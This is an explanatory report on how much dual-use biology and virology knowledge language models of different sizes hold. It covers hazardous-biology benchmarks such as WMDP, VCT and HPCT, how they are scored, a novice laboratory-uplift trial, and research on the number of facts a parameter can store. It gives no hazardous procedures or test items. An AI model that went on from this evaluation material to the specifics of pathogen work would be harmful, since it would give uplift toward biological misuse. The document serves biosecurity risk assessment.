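# How language models' dual-use biology and virology knowledge depends on model size

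## Model size, specialist knowledge and the question of lag

Large language models get most of their knowledge from the large collections of documents they are trained on, which include biology textbooks and research papers. Some of this biology is dual-use, meaning that it serves medicine and research but could also be used to cause harm. Researchers have therefore written tests of how much a model knows about hazardous biology and how well it can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, which run on specialised chips in data centres. Other models are small enough to run on a home computer. The question here is whether these small models gain the same specialist knowledge soon after frontier models do.

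How quickly small models acquire the specialist knowledge of large ones matters because a provider can filter questions and answers, keep records, and close the accounts of people who misuse a model only while the model runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models anyone can download, states that after such a release the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. If specialist biology stays in models that only a provider hosts, the provider's safeguards cover nearly everyone who could reach it. That coverage would last only about a year if small models that people can run on their own machines acquired the same knowledge within that time.

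### Parameters and memory

A parameter is one of the numbers that a model learns in training. Everything the model retains from its training documents is stored in these numbers, and model size usually means how many of them there are. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model that runs on an ordinary desktop computer, has about 7 billion parameters, and the largest models whose size is public have more than a trillion.

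A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. The size of such a model can therefore be given as its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or its active parameters, which are the smaller share it uses for any one token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and uses four at a time, which gives it 20.9 billion total parameters and 3.6 billion active ones. The larger gpt-oss-120b also uses four at a time, but has 128 in each layer, which gives it 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones.

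The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, and so how fast the model runs and how much it costs to run. A low active count does little to reduce the memory needed, because any expert may be needed for the next token and the machine has to keep them all available. The total is also the more natural count to use for stored knowledge, since a fact may be stored in any of the experts, including those idle most of the time.

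How much memory the parameters take depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. A common format spends 16 bits on every parameter. Developers can compress a model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits, a step known as quantization, at some cost in precision. The sum is simple:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-20b would need 20.9 × 16 ÷ 8, or about 42 gigabytes. OpenAI stores the model's experts at 4.25 bits per parameter. If the whole model were stored that way, it would need 20.9 × 4.25 ÷ 8, or about 11 gigabytes.

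The published file is somewhat larger, at 12.8 gibibytes (13.7 gigabytes), because OpenAI compressed only the experts, which hold 19.1 billion parameters and take up 10.2 gigabytes. If the remaining 1.8 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add 3.6 gigabytes, and the total of 13.8 gigabytes nearly matches the published file. This fits the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the model runs on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory, and leaves a little room for the text being processed. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives about 65 gigabytes, which is also close to the size of its published file, and OpenAI states that this model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

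Developers do not agree on what counts as small, so it makes sense to define size classes by hardware. A small model has up to about 30 billion total parameters. At 4.25 bits each, these take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer graphics card. A mid-size model has about 30 to 200 billion and needs one or a few data-centre chips. Capability and date define a frontier model, whatever its parameter count, which is usually secret. Some models with public parameters have far more than 200 billion, and these are best described by their actual counts.

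| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Memory if every parameter took 4.25 bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 3.6 | 11 GB | small |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 5.1 | 62 GB | mid-size |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6 | 63 GB | mid-size |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 151 GB | above mid-size |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 850 GB | above mid-size |

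Model names are a poor guide to size. The French company Mistral released Mistral Small 3 in January 2025 with 24 billion parameters. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion, about five times as many, and needs at least four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or two of the newer H200, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) gives 284 billion parameters for its Flash model, which is small only in comparison with V4-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) describes Flash as the tier for faster and cheaper use and Pro as the tier for maximum capability.

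Mistral and DeepSeek publish their models' parameter counts. For closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, there is usually no published count to check a model's name against. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that have withheld parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. A table by the research institute Epoch AI has 25 entries for leading closed models from 2023 to 2025, but gives a parameter count for only one, GPT-4.

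In the same table, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting ties with the company's o3 at 83% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. This tie isn't evidence for or against small models catching up with large ones, because "mini" refers to a price tier and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many parameters o4-mini has, or whether it would fit on a home computer.

### Small, open-weight and cheap

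People often run together three gaps between models that have different causes and can close at different speeds.

This section compares small models with large ones, measured by total parameters. This differs from comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, because open-weight models can also be very large. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it became the largest open-weight model available, with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Decoder put the next two, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, at 1.1 trillion and 754 billion. At 4.25 bits per parameter, V4-Pro would fill eleven 80-gigabyte chips. Its release therefore removed the provider's control over who uses it, but the model is too large for a home computer. People could still rent the hardware, so very large open-weight models raise a separate concern from small ones. A finding that open-weight models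 are close behind closed ones does not show how much small models know.

According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten per year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of that fall came from economic forces and more efficient hardware, neither of which makes a model smaller. A mixture-of-experts design can also lower the price per token without reducing the total number of parameters. Mistral Small 4, for example, costs 15 US cents per million input tokens but needs a small rack of data-centre chips. Falling prices show that more people can afford to use hosted models, whose providers can still monitor how they are used.

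The gap between small and large models can be measured as a lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a model of a stated smaller size reaching the same score. If a frontier model first scores 60% on a test in January of one year, and the first model under 30 billion parameters to do so appears the following January, the lag for that size and score is twelve months. The lag may be different for another size limit, score or test. If no small model has reached the score yet, only a minimum lag is known.

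Epoch AI has estimated such a lag at roughly 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one top-end gaming card, based on general benchmarks and data up to August 2025. It reported the lag for open-weight models of any size separately. The 6-to-12-month figure may not carry over to specialist biology, for two reasons. First, Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Second, Epoch used GPQA Diamond, a broad academic test called MMLU-Pro, a composite index and a ranking based on users' votes, none of which specifically tests the rare facts that specialist knowledge involves.

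### Long-tail knowledge

Most facts appear in few of the documents a model was trained on, and these facts are called long-tail knowledge. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measures how common a fact is by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. If the question is which city the poet Dante was born in, the count covers documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and there are plenty. For a minor poet of the same century, whose birthplace appears in one local history and a footnote, there may be two. The questions have the same form and neither takes any reasoning, but far fewer training documents give the answer to the second.

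Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. Its accuracy was about 25% when about ten training documents contained both the subject and the answer, and above 55% when ten thousand did. To check whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, the researchers looked at human raters' answers to a second set of questions. The raters, who had the relevant encyclopedia article in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, whereas BLOOM, which had to answer from memory, did badly on such questions.

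The pattern has persisted in the larger and better-trained models that followed BLOOM. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that growth in scale has raised average performance while failures on infrequent and domain-specific knowledge continue. Much of specialist virology is plausibly knowledge of this kind, since it concerns details that only a few laboratories work on and write up. If so, small models could keep pace with frontier models on general tests and still lag far behind them on specialist virology.

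There are three broad views in the dispute over whether small models catch up with large ones in specialist knowledge. The first is that a model's knowledge depends on its size, because small models lack the capacity to store enough rare facts. The second is that small models soon catch up, because better training methods keep fitting the same performance into fewer parameters. The third is that knowledge depends on the training data and the documents a model is given, because a model of any size can only know what its training material contained, and can read the rest if someone supplies the text.

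It is hard to choose between these views from a few scores, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b show. At their highest reasoning setting, they score 91.7% and 92.5% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, which draws more on knowledge. The wider gap on GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI attributes to the smaller model's size, favours the first view. But the smaller model also took almost ten times less computing time to train, so size is not the only difference between them. In support of the second view, gpt-oss-20b performed about as well on common benchmarks as o3-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had released only six months earlier, although o3-mini's size is unknown.

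The comparison also gives the third view some support. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the larger model led by 4.0 percentage points when neither model could use tools and by 1.7 points when both could. However, OpenAI filtered both models' training data for harmful content, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge. This makes the effect of size on biology knowledge harder to measure, because a low score for gpt-oss-20b on a test of hazardous biology could mean either that the model was too small to hold the facts or that they were missing from its training data.

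## The hazardous-biology tests and what their scores mean

Scores also depend on how a test is designed and marked, and the common biology tests differ widely in both. On one test, a score of 50% is only twice what random guessing would get, while on another it would put a model ahead of almost every specialist who has tried the questions.

### Tests that list the possible answers

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has the simplest format, with four options and one right answer for each question. A group of academics and technical consultants, some of them from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, wrote the questions, which cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions,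 according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI.

The test is a proxy because its writers left out sensitive information and instead chose facts that are closely related to hazardous knowledge or needed to learn it. This let them publish the questions so that other researchers could check whether a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model had worked. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model that scores high is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

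The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more practical, with 322 questions about troubleshooting in virology laboratories, many of which include an image. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the test with the Center for AI Safety and 57 expert virologists, many of whom drew on problems from their own experiments. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential and left out both general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

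SecureBio modelled two text-only tests on VCT, using the same select-all format. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine molecular biology laboratory methods. The current HPCT has 100 questions and the current MBCT has 200, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for the open-weight model Beam. Because the two tests share a format, comparing a model's scores on them can help show whether it is weaker on specialist pathogen work than on ordinary laboratory biology.

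ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of tests that the research organisation FutureHouse built to measure how useful AI models are to biologists. It is not specifically about hazards. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with an error added and describes the disappointing result. The model has to choose the change that would fix the procedure.

### Tests that require a written answer

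OpenAI turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) also describes the company's own test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used, then wrote three questions on each, 156 in total. Each question is about a realistic mistake and its consequences. Scientists who adapted a published procedure had to change at least several steps. OpenAI intends the test to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down.

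World Class Biology (WCB), another SecureBio test, has 96 questions about research scenarios across advanced biology. SecureBio says only a handful of leading experts have the knowledge required, so WCB comes closest of these tests to testing long-tail knowledge. Markers compare each answer with a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. In Reflection AI's evaluation, three language models marked the answers by majority vote, so a WCB score depends partly on the choice of markers.

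| Test | Questions | Answer format | Chance score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | choose one of four | 25% | about 60% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 in OpenAI's version | choose one (original) or short answer (OpenAI) | near 0% for short answers | 79% (original) |
| VCT | 322 | select all that are true | about 2% | 22.1% |
| HPCT | 100 | select all that are true | about 2% | 31% |
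| MBCT | 200 | select all that are true | about 2% | 32.5% |
| WCB | 96 | free answer | near 0% | under 14% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | short answer | near 0% | none given |

The expert scores for ProtocolQA and for the whole of WMDP, not just its biology part, come from AI Frontiers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides the expert scores for HPCT and MBCT. For WCB, Reflection AI cites SecureBio's statement that 14% is above the average score of the PhD biologists who tried it. Experts usually answered a selection of questions suited to their field, whereas models answer all of them.

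### Why experts score only 22.1% on VCT

On a four-option question, a guesser is right one time in four. On a select-all question, the guesser has to decide for each statement whether it is true. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, only one of which earns credit:

chance score = 1 ÷ 2ⁿ

That gives a guesser a 1 in 16 (6.3%) chance with four statements, 1 in 128 (0.8%) with seven and 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) with ten. If every length from four to ten statements were equally common, a guesser would average about 1.8% over the whole test, compared with 25% on WMDP-Bio.

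The same rule lowers the scores of people who know the subject well. If an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21%. A score of 22.1% is therefore about what to expect from someone who judges roughly four statements in five correctly. This calculation is only a rough guide, because questions vary in length and errors tend to cluster, but it shows how much the lack of partial credit lowers scores.

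The questions are also hard. The experts had not seen them before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and they could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to novices from non-scientific backgrounds, who scored 5.1% with internet access and up to 90 minutes per question. The experts scored more than four times as high in at most a third of the time. Ho and Berg note that some questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

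The scoring rule also affects comparisons between model sizes. A model that is right about 90% of individual statements would score about 48% on seven-statement questions, more than twice the 21% of a model that is right about 80%. Select-all scoring can therefore turn a moderate difference in knowledge into a large difference in score. Four-option questions shrink the difference because some guesses are right. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70%, and one that knows 80% scores 85%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point difference in score.

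Some reports give the share of experts that a model outperforms, which can also mislead. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on VCT. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, which put it at the 100th percentile even though it got nearly half the questions wrong. A higher score would not raise its percentile.

### What distorts comparisons between sizes

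A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. Ho and Berg plotted models' results on publicly described biology tests. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. By mid-2025, they had clearly passed the experts and were approaching perfect scores on most of the tests. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored about 87% on WMDP, according to AI Frontiers.

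Saturation makes small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Once a frontier model answers nearly every question correctly, its score can barely rise, while a small model's score can keep rising. The scores converge even if the frontier model is still acquiring rarer knowledge that the test doesn't cover. A short lag before small models match a frontier model's score on WMDP-Bio is therefore weak evidence that they have caught up in specialist biology.

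Models can beat the expert score on a test and still have room to improve. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models called VCT saturated because models had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the highest score at the time was 43.8% and it is implausible that more than half the questions were faulty. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ten months later, which supports their view.

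Changing a test's format can also bring scores back down. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, reports accuracy between 26% and 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and type of task. It requires written answers and includes more realistic tasks, such as those where the model must first find a document. High scores on the original evidently came partly from its easier format, though the two tests also contain different questions.

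Scores on different versions of the same test are also hard to compare. Models that cannot process images can take only the text-only part of VCT, and SecureBio plots those scores separately from scores on the full test. In July 2026, SecureBio also released a revised version, VCT-V2, with 279 questions, of which 107 are text-only. Reflection AI reports that Beam scored 52% on those 107. GPT-5.5 also scored 52%, but on the original 322 questions with images. The two models answered different questions, and only GPT-5.5 had to interpret pictures, so their equal scores are not evidence that they know the same amount of virology.

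A smaller set of questions also gives a less certain score. If the questions are a sample of the many that virologists might have written, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points on 107 questions, compared with about 5.5 points on 322. Running the model again reduces the random variation in its answers but does not enlarge the sample of questions. The answer format also needs checking because, as Ho and Berg point out, models find VCT questions easier as single-choice or open questions than in the select-all version.

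Refusals can change a ranking completely. Many models decline to answer questions that look hazardous, and some evaluators count each refusal as a wrong answer. The alternative is a refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the questions the model declined:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers ÷ questions answered

In SecureBio's 2026 comparison, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on HPCT and refused 0.1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of that test. If refusals count as errors, Opus 4 scored below 10%, less than a third of the expert score, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on the refusal-corrected measure. Opus 4 also refused more than half of MBCT, although that test covers only routine laboratory methods.

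Neither figure measures what Opus 4 knows. The first mostly reflects how often it refused to answer. The second comes from the fewer than one in ten questions it answered, which may be easier or more general than the ones it refused. SecureBio marks the results of any model that refuses more than a quarter of a test. Reflection AI counts refusals as errors on VCT, HPCT and MBCT, and reports both measures only for WCB, where Beam's score rises from 37.9% to 39.8% after correction for refusals. If hosted frontier models refuse more than small open-weight ones, uncorrected scores will understate the gap in knowledge between them.

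Leaked questions are harder to detect. Once a question and its answer are online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer correctly only because it remembers the test. Li and colleagues published WMDP deliberately, and LAB-Bench is also public. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found LAB-Bench questions online in full, along with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to that exam early.

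The virology questions that SecureBio supplies to OpenAI are unpublished, and the procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not available online, according to OpenAI. Such tests are a useful check on public ones, where Epoch AI's warning about benchmark tuning in small open models applies most strongly. If a small model did well on WMDP-Bio but poorly on an unpublished test, one possible explanation would be leaked questions or tuning, and another would be that the unpublished tests are harder.

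### Which test is most informative

Ho and Berg compared VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of WMDP, the three sets of questions that appeared most often in AI companies' reports on biological risk. They consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the other two because it tests tacit knowledge relevant to work with animal pathogens. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench, relies on artificial errors in published procedures, and a person in a real laboratory could look up the correct version.

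VCT also has a low chance score and plenty of room above the best results, which makes it useful for comparing model sizes. WCB tests rare knowledge more directly, but it has fewer than a hundred questions and no answer key that a computer can apply mechanically. A gap between model sizes would be more convincing if it appeared on both tests. The gap could still reflect recall, reasoning or both, because troubleshooting requires some of each.

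Ho and Berg are cautious even about VCT. They think a poor score on such tests is a good indication that a model adds little risk, but a good score is hard to interpret because written questions don't measure hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, but they accept that only physical trials could settle this.

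### Test scores and laboratory results

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use frontier language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous exchanges. The researchers chose the models for their results on VCT, ProtocolQA and a related test.

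The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On a written test, by contrast, novices had done much better with models of the same generation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored 27.7% on VCT, above the expert score, compared with 5.1% for novices without them.

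So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, so it does not show that language models were useless in the laboratory. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were some signs of a benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence therefore counts against a very large effect on novices, but a modest one is still possible.

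Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

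The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. The trial also did not compare frontier models with small ones. If a small model reaches a frontier model's VCT score a year later, it has caught up on written troubleshooting questions, but it is unknown whether the two would be equally useful to someone working in a laboratory.

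## The view that rare knowledge needs parameters

On this view, small models lack specialist facts because they have too few parameters to store them. The argument is that a model has to store any fact it cannot work out from what else it knows, that each parameter holds a limited amount of information, and that training stores facts that appear often before those that appear rarely. A small model trained on text about everything would therefore fill up with common facts and miss rare ones, including much of specialist virology.

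If this view is right, better training methods will barely improve small models' recall of rare facts. A 20-billion-parameter model from 2026 should recall about as many of them as a model of the same size from 2023, and only a much larger model could match frontier models.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Nobody can deduce the year a small provincial museum opened. General knowledge narrows it to perhaps 500 years, and picking one of them takes about 9 bits of information, because nine yes-or-no questions can separate 2⁹, or 512, possibilities. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls such facts incompressible. Better training may help a model reason with fewer parameters, but the model still needs those 9 bits to give the right year.

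Other facts follow a pattern, so a model can guess them. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a register of real companies and then asked about companies that were not in the training data. A model could sometimes give the right longitude for an unfamiliar company because the company's name included its region. Specialist virology probably contains both kinds of fact, since a virologist can infer some results from how related viruses behave but has to remember others. The argument from storage applies only to the results that nobody can infer.

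Models also use capacity to store facts they could in principle derive, leaving less for facts they can't. Lu and colleagues taught a model facts in both directions, such as who a company's legal representative is and which company a given person represents. Learning both directions took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts.

### Measuring what a parameter holds

No one knows how many facts a real training collection contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented facts about up to 20 million made-up people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, picking every value at random from a fixed list. Because the choices were random, knowing one fact about a person doesn't help predict another, so they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contain. With 200 possible birth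 cities, a birth city is worth log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The facts about one person, including a randomly chosen pronoun but not the name, total 47.6 bits. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not Bojie Li, who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.)

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote these facts up as short biographies, trained models on nothing else, and looked at the probability each model gave to the correct values. In simplified form:

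bits stored for one fact = log₂(number of possible values × probability given to the right one)

A model scores the full 7.6 bits for a person's birth city if it gives the right city a probability of 1, 5.6 bits if it gives it 1/4, and zero if it gives it 1/200, the same probability as an even guess among the 200 cities. The model's storage in bits per parameter is its total score across all facts divided by its number of parameters.

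The main experiments used models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When there were few people to learn about, a model learned nearly everything and had capacity to spare. As the number of people grew, storage levelled off at a little over 2 bits per parameter, and no model went above 2.3. Deep, narrow models did about as well as shallow, wide ones. After training on questions about half of the people, the models could use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half, although models filled to the limit lost some accuracy.

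Two bits per parameter is close to a best case, in which every fact appears 1,000 times during training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure. They suggest that a single pass through a large web crawl might expose a model a million times to the fact that Washington is the US capital. A finding that appears in two virology papers gets two exposures from the same pass.

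Model design also matters more for rarer facts. At 1,000 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored as much as the older GPT-2 design. At 100 exposures, the GPT-2 design stored about 1.3 times as much as they did. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to a component of the newer designs that is harder to train.

Compression can also reduce how much knowledge a model stores. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect, but rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. This matters for small models because many of them fit on a consumer graphics card only at about 4 bits per parameter. However, Allen-Zhu and Li used one compression method and applied it after training. They suggest that good 4-bit models may need compression built into training, so a model prepared that way might lose less.

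They also tested a mixture-of-experts design with 32 experts in each layer, which used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Storage per total parameter fell by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100. It would have fallen about elevenfold if only active parameters could store facts. Total parameters are therefore the right count for knowledge, and the size classes in this report are based on them.

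Li, Morris and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using a method that separates memorised text from general patterns. The two figures differ by a factor of almost two, which is unsurprising because the studies measured different things. The argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, because if capacity is a fixed number of bits per parameter, a model with a fiftieth of the parameters can hold only about a fiftieth as much.

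### From invented facts to real ones

Lu and colleagues found the same proportionality with real facts, taken from a register of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while still recalling at least 95% of them exactly, and found that capacity rose linearly with size. The line they fitted to their smallest models also predicted the capacity of a model about eight times larger, with roughly 500 million parameters in total.

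Capacity also rose with the number of passes through the facts, levelling off at about 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any facts to the required accuracy. A general model usually makes about one pass through its training text, so a fact is repeated only if it appears in the text more than once.

Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. That is about 67 parameters per fact, which at 1 bit per parameter could store 67 bits, whereas a founding year needs only 9. Names and identification numbers carry more information than years, but their models may also have stored facts less efficiently than those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The estimate is also an extrapolation to a model about 2,000 times larger than any that Lu and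 colleagues trained.

Their experiments on frequency bear directly on the claim that models learn common facts first. When a model learned two kinds of facts together, it memorised a much larger share of the more frequent kind, at the expense of the rarer kind. The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on facts about who wrote which book recalled 76.1% of them, but after further training on the longitudes of companies, it recalled none of the book facts. A rare fact that appears once, early in training, may be lost in the same way, though the loss should be less complete because general training mixes topics throughout.

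The claim that rare facts in particular need large models goes back to Kandpal and colleagues, who showed in their work on BLOOM that accuracy falls steeply when few training documents contain the answer. They also compared BLOOM models of different sizes. Li reports that accuracy on rare facts rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with an R² of 0.98, meaning that the fitted line accounted for 98% of the variation in scores. Comparing models from one family also removes many of the differences in data and methods between developers' models.

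### Why each tenfold increase adds the same number of points

Capacity grows in proportion to model size, but accuracy grows only with the logarithm of size, because most facts are rare. The frequency of facts on the web roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often.

Suppose a model stores facts in order of frequency. Under Zipf's law, the 9,000 facts ranked 1,001 to 10,000 get about as many mentions in total as the 90,000 facts ranked 10,001 to 100,000. If people ask about facts as often as texts mention them, learning the second group improves accuracy by only as much as learning the first, even though it takes ten times the storage. Every tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds the same number of points:

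accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(parameters)

Here *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in size, and *a* sets the starting level.

This line describes a test that mixes common and rare facts. On a test of only rare facts, all small models should score close to zero, and scores should climb steeply once models are large enough to learn facts that rare.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

To measure this directly, Li built a test of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of 200, from the capital of Norway in the easiest tier to the country where an obscure hill stands in the hardest. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, and many of these asked when a university, journal, museum or bridge was founded. Another 345 asked for a computer scientist's research area and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li wrote or added the remaining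 97 by other means, and later dropped 89 of the questions in the full set as ambiguous or wrong.

Six reference models of increasing capability determined the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that answered it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions that none of them answered correctly. The scores below are for Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model from Google, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google frontier model from 2025. Neither was a reference model.

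| Tier | Reference model that first answered | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 98% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 64% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 36% | 95% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1,000 billion | 15% | 82% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 6% | 58% |
| 7 | none | 8% | 22% |
| Average | | 46.5% | 79.5% |

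The two models perform equally well on common facts, but by the fifth tier the small model answers fewer than one question in six, while the frontier model still answers four in five.

Li measured the effect of size in 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score (R² = 0.910). On the fitted line, a model with 30 billion parameters scores about 48% and one with 1.6 trillion about 75%. When Li left each model out in turn and estimated its size from its score alone, the estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

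Li tested 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, which raised scores by only 2.3 points on average. There was no gain in the hardest tier, as expected if models can't work out those answers by reasoning.

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Part of this difference may be an artefact. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), who checked an early version of the work in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, point out that most of the active counts fell between about 10 and 40 billion, and a measure that varies so little cannot explain much. They also compared the typical error in estimating a model's size, and active parameters did only about 13% worse than total parameters. The controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li is better evidence that total size is what matters.

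The most important result for the question of lag is Li's finding that, among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score clearly higher than older ones of the same size. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33), which is indistinguishable from zero and only a tenth of what a proposed "density law" of steadily shrinking models would predict.

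Google's small models show the same pattern. Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8%, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5%, and Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger, scored 47.0%. Models of a given size have improved quickly on tests that draw more on reasoning. Li found a gain of about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. A small model can therefore catch up with last year's frontier models on those tests while its recall of rare facts hardly changes.

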